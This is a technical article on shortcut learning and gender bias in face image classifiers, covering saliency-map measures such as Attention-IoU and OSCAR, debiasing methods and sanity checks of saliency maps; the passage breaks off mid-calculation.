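A test of the classifier's errors supports the result for lips. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, a 2022 paper on finding unlabelled shortcuts, divided CelebA test images into subgroups by gender and lipstick. An ordinary gender classifier was 53.9% accurate on its worst subgroup, presumably the few men with lipstick, which is hardly better than chance.

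The low rank of hair is harder to believe. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. The 2022 paper used a second network to split CelebA's images into two groups with the largest possible difference in the gender classifier's confidence. It separated pictures of the same long-haired woman by how much of her hair was visible, and the classifier was less confident in "female" when less hair showed. FaceX averages over the whole region, which could easily hide such an effect, so a low rank for a large region is poor evidence that the classifier ignores it.

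Kärkkäinen and Joo had earlier trained the same type of network on CelebA and on FairFace and compared their accuracy on faces from Twitter, news media and pictures of protests. The network trained on CelebA classified gender correctly for 94.7% of the women and 82.9% of the men. The one trained on FairFace was correct for 95.0% of the women and 95.9% of the men.

The CelebA network labelled 17% of the men in these everyday pictures female. If it had simply treated a face without make-up as male, it should instead have failed on many of the women. Kärkkäinen and Joo attribute the result to the larger number of women in CelebA, but the dataset has only 1.4 women for every man, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The earlier counts suggest a make-up shortcut in which the absence of make-up is only weak evidence for "male", and the result is still compatible with that.

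The CelebA network did worst on East Asian men, labelling 35% of them female. This fits the earlier suggestion that John and colleagues' classifier was already less confident about the East Asian men in the make-up photographs.

The FairFace network was also slightly better on CelebA's own photographs, at 98.1% against 97.1%. If it resembled the FairFace classifier that Sarridis and colleagues trained, a network can classify celebrities correctly without relying heavily on the lips.

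### How closely two maps overlap

Averaging by region requires an outline, and a label such as Young or Male has no region of its own. Serianni and colleagues therefore compared the Grad-CAM maps for two labels directly. Their measure, Attention-IoU, adapts intersection over union, a common way to compare two outlined areas, to maps with continuous values. It first scales each map so that its values add up to 1:

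$$B(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sum_i \hat M_{1,i}\,\hat M_{2,i}}{\sum_i\left(\frac{\hat M_{1,i}+\hat M_{2,i}}{2}\right)^2},\qquad \hat M_{k,i}=\frac{M_{k,i}}{\sum_{i'}M_{k,i'}}$$

where $i$ runs over the cells of the map. Identical maps score 1, and maps without any overlap score 0.

Take maps with only two cells, the eyes and the mouth. The gender map has the values 8 and 2, which become 0.8 and 0.2. The lipstick map has the values 2 and 3, which become 0.4 and 0.6. The score is

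$$\frac{0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.6}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=\frac{0.44}{0.52}\approx 0.85$$

This is high for two maps that disagree about which cell matters more. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$B=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat M_{1,i}-\hat M_{2,i})^2}{\sum_i(\hat M_{1,i}+\hat M_{2,i})^2}$$

In the example, the fraction is $0.32/2.08\approx 0.15$. Squaring shrinks moderate differences, so scores for face maps tend to be high. The lowest score among the 39 labels that Serianni and colleagues compared with Male was 0.63, for Black_Hair.

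They first tried the measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, in which the network has to tell water birds from land birds. They varied the share of training birds on a matching background from 50% to 100%, kept the test images evenly mixed, and averaged the results of 20 networks. They compared each map with the outline of the bird instead of with another map. As the share rose, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap with the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy therefore lost 74% of its value and the overlap 42%, although the paper describes the two declines as almost exactly proportional. Both declines are what we would expect if the networks relied increasingly on the background.

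This relationship disappeared on CelebA, where, for 17 labels that belong to a particular region, overlap with that region did not track worst-group accuracy. A network can use many correlated cues in a face, but little besides the bird and the background in a Waterbirds image.

Serianni and colleagues trained another 20 networks on CelebAMask-HQ. The gender maps favoured the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and the lipstick maps nearly matched them, with a similarity score of 0.94, the highest for any label. Although lipstick is worn only on the mouth, the lipstick maps were only slightly brighter there than the gender maps, and they also highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair. The networks apparently judged whether someone was wearing lipstick partly by whether the face looked like a woman's. FaceX had suggested the reverse, that gender predictions depended on the lips.

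The 0.94 may add little to what the labels already show. The networks seem to have predicted all 40 labels from the same feature maps, and their outputs for lipstick and gender were nearly opposite (absolute correlation 0.88), so Grad-CAM maps for the two are bound to look alike.

Labels that depart from the general trend are more informative. Mustache correlates only 0.51 with Male, since most men don't have one, yet its maps scored 0.90. The score was 0.94 on images of women and between 0.82 and 0.84 on images of men. A network can rule out a moustache on a woman just by recognising the face as a woman's, but on a man it has to look for the moustache.

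Glasses departed from the trend even further, with a correlation of 0.26 and a score of 0.86. The gender classifiers may have relied on glasses, as Arriaga and colleagues had suspected, or on some other gender cue in the same place. To check, Serianni and colleagues trained one set of gender classifiers only on people with glasses and another only on people without them. The maps emphasised the mouth for the first set and the eyes for the second. The team concluded that glasses hide the features around the eyes that indicate gender, and that the glasses and gender labels depend on different features in the same place.

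The experiment shows that the eye region contains gender cues other than glasses, and that saliency maps can match even when the networks use different features. It does not show that the original classifiers ignored glasses. If everyone in a training set wears glasses, their presence is unrelated to gender, so a network trained on it cannot learn to use them as a cue. Adding glasses to photographs of the same faces and measuring the change in confidence would test the 2017 suspicion directly. Label errors should be a minor problem, since the two annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about glasses on only 3 of 1,000 images, fewer than for any other label.

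Serianni and colleagues found a similar trend with EfficientNetV2, another convolutional network. *SegDebias* (2025) later applied a version of their measure to CLIP, which matches images with text and here used a vision transformer to process the images. The paper replaced Grad-CAM with the transformer's attention weights and kept only the patches that held half of the total weight, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

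### Blond hair and wavy hair

Blond hair and wavy hair occupy the same part of the picture and are about equally correlated with gender in the networks' outputs, at 0.34 and 0.37. But the blond maps scored 0.72 against the gender maps and the wavy maps 0.65, mainly because the blond maps were brighter around the eyes and nose. One explanation Serianni and colleagues considered is that the label for wavy hair might be too inconsistent to produce good maps. Another is that an unlabelled confounder might link blond hair to gender.

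They tested for a confounder by changing the training data. For each hair label, they drew training sets of equal size in which the label's correlation with Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The values are negative because both kinds of hair are more common among the women. In a set of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, half of them with wavy hair, a correlation of −0.5 means that 3,750 of the women and 1,250 of the men have it. At −0.1, 2,750 of the women and 2,250 of the men do. If the overlap with the gender map came only from these proportions, it should shrink as the correlation weakens.

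The trend appeared for wavy hair but not for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues measured it with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of results in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For wavy hair, $\tau$ was 0.785, so about 89% of the pairs were in the right order. For blond hair it was 0.007, so only about half were, as expected by chance. They inferred that a hidden confounder probably links blond hair to gender, and that methods which rebalance the data might therefore struggle.

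A confounder such as hair length could produce this result. Resampling by hair colour and gender changes the sizes of the four subgroups but not the kind of picture in each. If blond women in CelebA tend to have longer hair than other women, they still do after resampling, so a network can still use length, which it might also use for gender. *DDB* (2025) reports that blond hair in CelebA is correlated with long and wavy hair. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searched inside a CelebA-trained network for patterns that cause biased errors and found one that seemed to respond to the length and shape of hair rather than its colour. The pattern correlated only weakly with the gender label, yet suppressing it improved worst-group accuracy.

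But hair length does not fit the maps very well. A network that used it should have a map brighter at the hair, but the blond maps differed from the wavy ones mostly at the eyes and nose. Eyebrow colour is a simpler explanation. People with blond hair often have light eyebrows, and when Sarridis and colleagues planted blond hair as a gender cue, the eyebrows also ranked high, which they attributed to the link between the two colours. A network can reasonably judge hair colour from the eyebrows, which lie where the gender maps are also bright. The overlap would then have the same cause as the one for glasses, where two labels depend on different features in the same place. It would also persist after resampling, because eyebrow colour goes with hair colour in both men and women.

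The inconsistent labels could explain why the maps for wavy hair did change. The two annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about wavy hair on 299 of 1,000 images and about blond hair on 101. In CelebA itself, the labels for duplicate pictures differed in 441 of 5,068 pairs for wavy hair and in 112 for blond hair. When the hair alone is a poor guide to the label, a network gains more from using the person's gender, so its maps should change more when gender becomes less useful. The resampling did not rule this out. Randomly changing some of the blond labels and repeating the experiment would show whether the maps for blond hair then change as those for wavy hair did. A hidden confounder is still a plausible explanation, but the maps can be explained without one.

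The errors of blond-hair classifiers point to some dependence on gender or something tied to it. In the 2022 paper on unlabelled shortcuts, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 37.9% on its worst group, which for this task is usually blond men. Pictures of blond men are not especially hard to judge. *SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model with no special training for the task, whether the person in each picture had blond hair. It was right on 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women. However, it tended to label people blond too readily, and was right on only 81.7% of the non-blond men and 74.8% of the non-blond women. *SpurLens* notes that many of the disputed hair colours are ambiguous even to people.

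### Maps for a label that records an opinion

CelebA's Attractive label is a matter of opinion, whereas blond hair has a correct answer in most pictures. The annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about attractiveness on 377 of 1,000 images. In their 2026 audit, Park and He grouped CelebA's other labels into seven bundles of labels that tend to occur together. One bundle combines make-up, jewellery, smiling and youth, and another combines facial hair, signs of age, heavier build and neckties. About 75% of the women and 28% of the men in the make-up bundle had the Attractive label, compared with 6% and 10% in the facial-hair bundle. Women received the label more often overall, but their rate fell far more than men's outside the youthful, made-up look. The figure for women in the facial-hair bundle is uncertain because the bundle contains so few of them. When Park and He repeated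 the grouping without the Male label, women appeared in only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding bundle.

They then averaged Grad-CAM maps of a classifier trained to predict the label. The maps for young women highlighted the nose and mouth, while those for older men were brightest on the upper forehead. Receding hair is a possible explanation for the forehead result, though Park and He do not propose it. They call this part of the audit exploratory and also warn that the location of the bright areas can be compared between groups, but not their strength. Young women and older men differ in both age and gender, so the difference between their maps cannot be attributed with certainty to either one alone.

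Another reason for caution is that Park and He trained only the last layer of the network and left the rest as trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The maps therefore show where general-purpose visual patterns helped to predict the label. A network with every layer trained on faces might rely on other parts of the image.

The forehead map may also partly reflect the classifier's mistakes, because some of the 64 highest-scoring older men may not have had the label. The classifier's average precision, which is high when the images with the label receive the highest scores, was 0.95 for young women and only 0.40 for older men. Average precision tends to be lower when few images have the label, as among older men, which may explain part of the gap.

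Park and He also predicted the Attractive label from CelebA's other labels, without using the images. This let them identify which of the labelled traits were associated with attractiveness. Heavy make-up made a prediction of "attractive" more likely for both men and women, while lipstick and smiling generally made it more likely for women and less likely for men. Annotators may have relied on make-up when judging attractiveness, as they may have for the Male label, so a classifier that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Park and He caution that rebalancing the photographs may not remove such associations, because they can come from the annotators' judgments.

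## Changing the training data after a map exposes a shortcut

When a saliency map exposes a shortcut, the obvious response is to rebalance the training photographs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced the saliency method of that name. They trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but scored only 82% in a later test. Its saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

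The researchers put more female doctors and male nurces into the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and trained the network again. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The paper compares the two networks' maps on three photographs. Both networks recognised the nurse in one photograph, but the first network's map highlighted her face, while the retrained network's map highlighted her short sleeves. In each of the other two, the first network mistook a doctor for a nurse, and its map highlighted the face and hair. The retrained network classified both doctors correctly, and its maps highlighted the white coat and stethoscope.

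The original set contained about 195 male and 55 female doctors, and about 17 male and 233 female nurses. A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on about $(195+233)/500\approx 86\%$ of these photographs, but on only half of a test set balanced by gender. If the test set was close to balanced, a network that scored 82% must have used much information besides gender.

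### What one comparison can prove

The improvement from 82% to 90% is evidence that the second training set was better, provided that both networks were tested on the same images. The paper does not specify whether they were, or how many test images there were. With 100 images, a difference of eight points could be due to chance.

Even a large test would not show that the gender balance caused the improvement, because the photographs had also changed. For example, pictures of male nurses may show more of the uniform than the pictures they replaced. A control would replace the same number of images with new pictures of male doctors and female nurses. Training each network several times from different random starting weights would show how much the accuracy varies from the starting weights alone.

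Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, ran a more systematic version of the experiment. They collected their own pictures of doctors and nurses, balanced them for skin colour, and trained five networks on sets with different gender ratios. For each network, they counted how many of 200 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face, the head or gender-specific headwear.

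| Men to women among doctors (reversed for nurses) | Average accuracy | Female doctors | Male nurses | Maps on face or head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 38 of 200 |
| 3 to 1 | 76.6% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 40 of 200 |
| 1 to 1 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 32 of 200 |
| 1 to 3 | 76.4% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 36 of 200 |
| Only women | 73.0% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 38 of 200 |

Balancing a training set in which all the doctors were men raised average accuracy by eight points, as much as in the earlier study. But the number of saliency maps that highlighted the face or head fell only from 38 to 32, which could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the balanced network's maps would still have found 32 that seemed to show a gender bias. Tong and Kagal concluded that saliency maps are a poor guide to how biased a network is.

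This may be partly because they froze the convolutional layers. All five networks therefore computed the same feature maps for a given picture, and only the weights that Grad-CAM assigns to those feature maps could differ. Retraining every layer might have changed the saliency maps more.

The experiment also shows why ordinary testing misses such a shortcut. On test images with the same bias as its training set, the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses scored 79.3%, slightly better than the balanced network's 77.8%.

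### From a map to a new dataset

If a saliency map of a gender classifier is bright at the corners of the eyes, somebody has to name the suspected cue, such as make-up, because the map shows only its location. The training data cannot settle whether that cue is a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result that two different causal explanations can fit the same training data but lead to different predictions about which feature will keep working elsewhere. If nearly all the faces with make-up in a collection are female, we need outside knowledge to determine that make-up is the less reliable sign of gender.

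After a saliency map exposes a cue such as make-up as a shortcut, the next steps are to label every image for that cue and count the images in each combination of cue and class. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men, with make-up as common in each group as heavy make-up is in the same group in CelebA.

| Group | Found | Added | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
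| Women with make-up | 660 | 0 | 300 |
| Women without make-up | 340 | 0 | 300 |
| Men with make-up | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Men without make-up | 997 | 0 | 300 |

In the original photographs, 660 of the 663 faces with make-up are female. In the new training set, half of the faces with make-up are female, and make-up alone does not predict gender. Achieving this balance requires 297 more pictures of men in make-up, because equal groups of women and men in make-up would otherwise have only three pictures each.

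Keeping all the old and new pictures would give the network more to learn from, but 69% of the faces with make-up would still be female. Leaving out every face with make-up would remove the correlation between make-up and gender without requiring new photographs, but it would leave the network unprepared for people who wear make-up. The mascara-free datasets proposed for iris research have a similar drawback.

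The new photographs can also introduce a new confounder, such as stage lighting if all 297 come from theatre productions. Including some pictures of every group from each source would be safer.

The last steps are to retrain the network with the same settings and test it separately on each of the four groups, using people who are not in the training set. With 100 test images in a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/100}=4$ percentage points. It rises to 13 points with nine images, the number of men wearing makeup in the test set that *Bias Mimicking* rejected. A new saliency map is also worth making, but subgroup accuracy is better evidence that the shortcut has gone, because Tong and Kagal's maps changed so little.

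### Adding discordant examples in steps

A single retraining can succeed by luck, so it helps to change the data in several steps and check whether the results change with each step. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called OSCAR. One of its tasks was to classify people in CelebA as blond or non-blond, with gender as the shortcut.

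OSCAR compares three networks. The test model, the one under suspicion, trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The baseline model learned the same task from a nearly balanced set, with 1,374 blond men and 2,500 images in each of the other groups. The gender model trained on the same images as the baseline, but learned to predict gender.

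The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for all three networks on the same test images. They divided each map into blocks, ranked the blocks by average brightness and took the median rank of each block over all the images. This gives one list of ranks per network. The test model and the gender model might have similar lists simply because both rely on the middle of the picture, as the baseline may do too. The team therefore calculated the partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the baseline can account for:

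$$\rho_{TG\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{TG}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{GB}^2)}}$$

Here $\rho_{TG}$ is the ordinary correlation between the lists of the test and gender models, and $B$ is the baseline. If $\rho_{TG}=0.8$, $\rho_{TB}=0.5$ and $\rho_{GB}=0.3$, the partial correlation is $0.65/0.83\approx 0.79$, so the baseline explains very little of the resemblance.

With 25 discordant images per group, the partial correlation was 0.96 for the ResNet-50 network and 0.85 for InceptionV3, and worst-group accuracy was about 21% and 17%, respectively. The team then raised the number of discordant images per group to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, keeping the total at 10,000. As the number increased, worst-group accuracy rose, while the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative. The regions that contributed most to the correlation shifted from the lower face towards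 the hair.

A trend across five training sets is much harder to attribute to a lucky training run than a single improvement is. The two highest steps are puzzling, though, because the paper says that at most 1,374 blond men were available for training. The team may have repeated some pictures or used fewer blond men than stated.

The negative values are also hard to interpret. Achara and colleagues take them as a sign that the test model had begun to avoid the regions the gender model used, but a partial correlation can be negative even when the two models' maps are positively correlated. If $\rho_{TG}$ falls to 0.2 and $\rho_{TB}$ rises to 0.9 in the example above, the partial correlation is about −0.17. As the test model comes to resemble the baseline, controlling for the baseline leaves less variation to compare, and what remains may be mostly noise.

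Serianni and colleagues found that the overlap between blond and gender maps did not depend on the training proportions, which seems to contradict the falling correlation. But they varied the correlation between blond hair and gender only from −0.5 to −0.1, whereas in the OSCAR experiment its strength ranged from 0.99 down to 0.2. Achara and colleagues also found that comparing the two networks' maps directly, without the baseline, was less sensitive to the training data.

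OSCAR needs a gender label for every training image and a nearly balanced training set for the baseline. Anyone who has both could use the baseline instead. The method is more useful for auditing a network that someone else trained, or for deciding whether a correlation is harmful enough to justify discarding data.

The researchers also used the maps to correct the test model without retraining it. Just before the network averaged its last feature maps, they turned down the regions where the test model's map resembled the gender model's and turned up those where it resembled the baseline's. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet-50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for InceptionV3. When the mask values were shuffled to different positions, accuracy averaged only 21.1% and 27.1%, respectively. This shows that the location of the masked regions mattered, which is stronger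 evidence than the resemblance between the maps.

However, the team chose the strength of the mask using three quarters of the balanced test set and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, so the correction also depends on labelled discordant examples. Strong settings could reverse a region's influence. The method worked far less well on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. The team suggests that this is because signs of disease have no fixed location in the X-rays.

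### Information that a network encodes but does not use

A network can stop relying on gender and still encode it. Achara and colleagues tested for this by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the test model's last layer of features. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random man a higher "male" score than a random woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the AUC was 0.982 with 25 discordant images per group and 0.972 for the balanced baseline. Balancing the data had greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but gender was almost as easy to predict from the features as before.

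A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the last layer receives two features, $h_1$ for blond hair and $h_2$ for a masculine face, and computes

$$\text{score for "blond"}=w_1h_1+w_2h_2.$$

For a blond man, both features are 1. A biased network with weights of 1 and −1 gives him a score of 0, while a network with weights of 1 and 0 gives him a score of 1. A probe can predict gender from $h_2$ equally well in both networks, although only the biased one uses $h_2$ to compute the score. A probe's success at predicting gender from a network's features is therefore weak evidence that the network's decisions depend on gender.

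The team also removed the direction in the features that the probe had used to detect gender. This barely changed the predictions, even for the biased test model, which clearly relied on gender. They infer that the network's reliance was spread over many directions. So even when a network uses gender, its predictions may not depend much on the direction a probe finds.

### Correcting a network without new photographs

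When new photographs of a rare group can't be found, researchers have several ways to make better use of the existing ones. The simplest is reweighting, which gives each group the same total influence on training. In the example above, each of the three men with make-up would count as much as 332 men without it. However, a large network can memorise those three pictures without learning anything that helps it classify other men with make-up.

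Group-robust training, usually called Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ for its average error on group $g$. In practice, the training software adjusts the influence of every group as it goes along, increasing it for groups with large errors. Memorisation is a danger here too, so users penalise large weights heavily and stop training early. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains one network, gives more weight to the images it got wrong, and trains a second. As *Peel, Don't Whack* notes, all these methods need group labels for training or at least for validation.

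Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, relearns only the network's final weights, such as $w_1$ and $w_2$ above, from a small balanced set. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. The probe results are consistent with this, since a network can keep its gender features and stop using them.

Saliency maps can also become part of the training. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and the software adds a penalty when the network is sensitive to them:

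$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i S_i^2$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary error, $S_i$ is the saliency score of pixel $i$, $m_i$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty suits a watermark in the corner of a picture but not eyeliner, because marking those pixels also penalises any use of the eyelid beneath.

Two related methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, avoid the problem by working with features instead of pixels. Both compare images of the same class with and without the cue to estimate the direction $v$ in the network's features that separates them. P-ClArC removes the part of each image's features that lies along $v$. RR-ClArC keeps the features but adds the penalty $(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2$, where $\nabla_a f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the features, which trains the network to ignore changes along $v$.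 In principle, either method could separate eyeliner from eye shape if there are enough labelled images to estimate $v$.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates pictures that the training set lacks. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true label has also changed. Suppose the network stops labelling a woman blond after the generator makes her face more masculine. If the teacher still sees blond hair, the altered picture is added to the training set with the label "blond".

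Delzer and Bender compared five of these corrections in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They deliberately made the task hard by using only 800 training images for most datasets. In the two CelebA versions below, the network had to recognise either blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, or a smile, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images, which left eight training images in each of the two groups where it didn't match. The averages give equal weight to all four combinations of label and shortcut.

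| Correction | Blond, average | Blond, worst group | Smile, average | Smile, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 38.2% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.1% | 35.8% | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.0% | 39.4% | 56.3% | 4.8% |
| P-ClArC | 74.4% | 38.8% | 65.9% | 27.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% | 32.6% |
| CFKD | 79.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 51.2% |

CFKD had the highest average on both tasks, and on six of the nine datasets in the study. Some of the smaller differences mean little. The smallest group in the blond test set has 165 images, so if that was the worst group, the model misclassified only four more of its images after last-layer retraining.

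Last-layer retraining had little chance of helping with blond hair. The balanced set contained only 32 images, eight from each group, and the network had already trained on them. It classified all of them correctly before the correction began, which left almost no error to learn from. The method's inventors recommend images that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work with the same data. They also applied Group DRO to a network that was already biased, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. Earlier studies with hundreds of images in the rare groups reported much better results for both methods.

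CFKD, in contrast, had the advantage of a teacher network, which was trained on a balanced version of the data and stood in for a human expert. This substitution is reasonable for hair colour or a smile, which almost anyone could judge, but medical images would require a specialist. CFKD also failed on one of the two versions of a cancer dataset, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because they could not judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

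Choosing the settings for each method was also difficult. With two validation images in a discordant group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor network can easily get both images right. Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the group labels automatically by clustering saliency maps. This worked well for a simple artificial dataset, but in the blond-hair task the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender. The corrections reduce the number of new photographs needed, but somebody still has to find and label enough discordant examples to tell whether the corrections have worked.

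### Cues spread through the whole picture

Balancing a dataset for make-up doesn't remove any other difference between the pictures of women and men. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) investigated how many such differences exist in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They removed parts of the pictures, then trained and tested a gender classifier on what remained. These are the results for COCO.

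| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 0.796 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.754 |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 0.748 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
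| A white rectangle in place of the person, on black | 0.580 |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.580 |

A classifier given only the three numbers for an image's average colour predicted gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin. Removing object types did not solve the problem either. A classifier given only 30 of the 80 types, chosen at random, still had an AUC of 0.668.

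They conclude that removing all gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible, and would also remove objects and scenes that a network needs for other tasks. When they tested a method that learns to erase the pixels that reveal gender, 76.8% of the erased pixels belonged to the background. That figure is high partly because most of a picture is background. If people fill about 15% of a picture, as the team's measurements suggest, the method erased about a third of the person but only about a fifth of the background.

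An AUC of 0.58 also means that a classifier ranks only 58 of 100 random pairs correctly. A network that can use the face may gain little accuracy from such a weak cue, and Meister and colleagues stress that a network will not necessarily learn a cue just because it is present. Cropping a photograph to the face removes most of the background, but differences in colour and brightness remain, as in the iris studies, where images of eyes with makeup were darker. Meister and colleagues recommend deciding which cues are acceptable for a given use and reporting accuracy separately for each group, instead of trying to remove every gender cue from a dataset.

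### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* credits Li and colleagues (2023) with documenting this and calling it the Whac-a-Mole effect.

The 2,000 photographs from the earlier example show how this can happen. A rule based on make-up alone is right on 1,657 of them, or 83%. Suppose that hair length indicates the correct gender for 80% of the people in every group. A network that uses hair length only for faces without make-up is right on 1,730 photographs, or 86.5%, so hair length adds less than four percentage points. In the balanced set, make-up alone is right half of the time and hair length is still right 80% of the time, so hair length now adds 30 points. Training therefore favours the use of hair length much more strongly, even though it is no more reliable than before.

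The test on the four make-up groups would not reveal the change. A network that relied entirely on hair length would score 80% in every group, which looks fair, but it would still fail on women with short hair. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes much of the research on corrections for testing whether a network avoids a known shortcut but not whether it has learned anything relevant to the task.

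New saliency maps made after retraining can help reveal another shortcut, especially if the bright areas have moved from the eyes to the hair. Labelling the photographs for hair length as well would allow a proper test, but each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Gender and make-up give four groups. Adding hair length, glasses, earrings and smiling gives 64. With 300 photographs per group, the training set would need 19,200, including 300 of unsmiling men with make-up, long hair, glasses and earrings.

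## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

A saliency map justifies the work of relabelling and retraining only if it is right about the network. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe a faithful map as one that marks every region with a substantial influence on the output, and no other region. A map is therefore judged against what the network uses, even if that is irrelevant to the task. If a gender classifier relies on the wallpaper, a faithful map marks the wallpaper, and a map that marks the face instead is unfaithful even though it looks more sensible.

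Saliency maps can't be checked directly, because nobody has an independent record of what a trained network relies on. Comparing the methods doesn't provide one either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which map is correct often makes little sense, because each method defines influence differently. Researchers have therefore tested maps indirectly, by damaging the network or the photograph and measuring what changes.

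### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They showed that some saliency methods produce images much like an edge detector's. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. On a portrait, it would mark the eyes, brows and lips, and a reader could easily mistake the result for a saliency map of a gender classifier.

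The main test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones in steps, starting at the output and working down until no trained weights are left. After each step, the researchers made a new map of the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original map. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large object classifier. The researchers also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

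Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the photograph, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two. With both methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the trained weights in many layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores had become random, so the maps no longer consistently showed which pixels counted for or against the label.

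Multiplying by the pixel values produces the outline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, so the digit's shape appears even on the map of an untrained network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. These networks got more than 95% of their training images right by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A gender classifier could be tested the same way by assigning "male" and "female" at random and retraining. If a method still highlighted the corners of the eyes, its maps could not show what the network had learned from the real labels.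 *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing both checks.

Some methods still in use have a similar weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP first cut a picture into patches of similar colour, then estimate each patch's importance by hiding different combinations of patches. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the randomisation test to both. On two of the networks tested, the maps before and after full randomisation had a structural correlation of about 0.86, although they ranked the pixels quite differently. The outlines of the patches come from the photograph, so randomising the network doesn't change them.

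The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. Yet the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three patches score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 before randomisation and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 after it. The cosine similarity is

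$$\frac{1.0\times1.2+1.1\times1.1+1.2\times1.0}{1.0^2+1.1^2+1.2^2}=\frac{3.61}{3.65}\approx 0.99,$$

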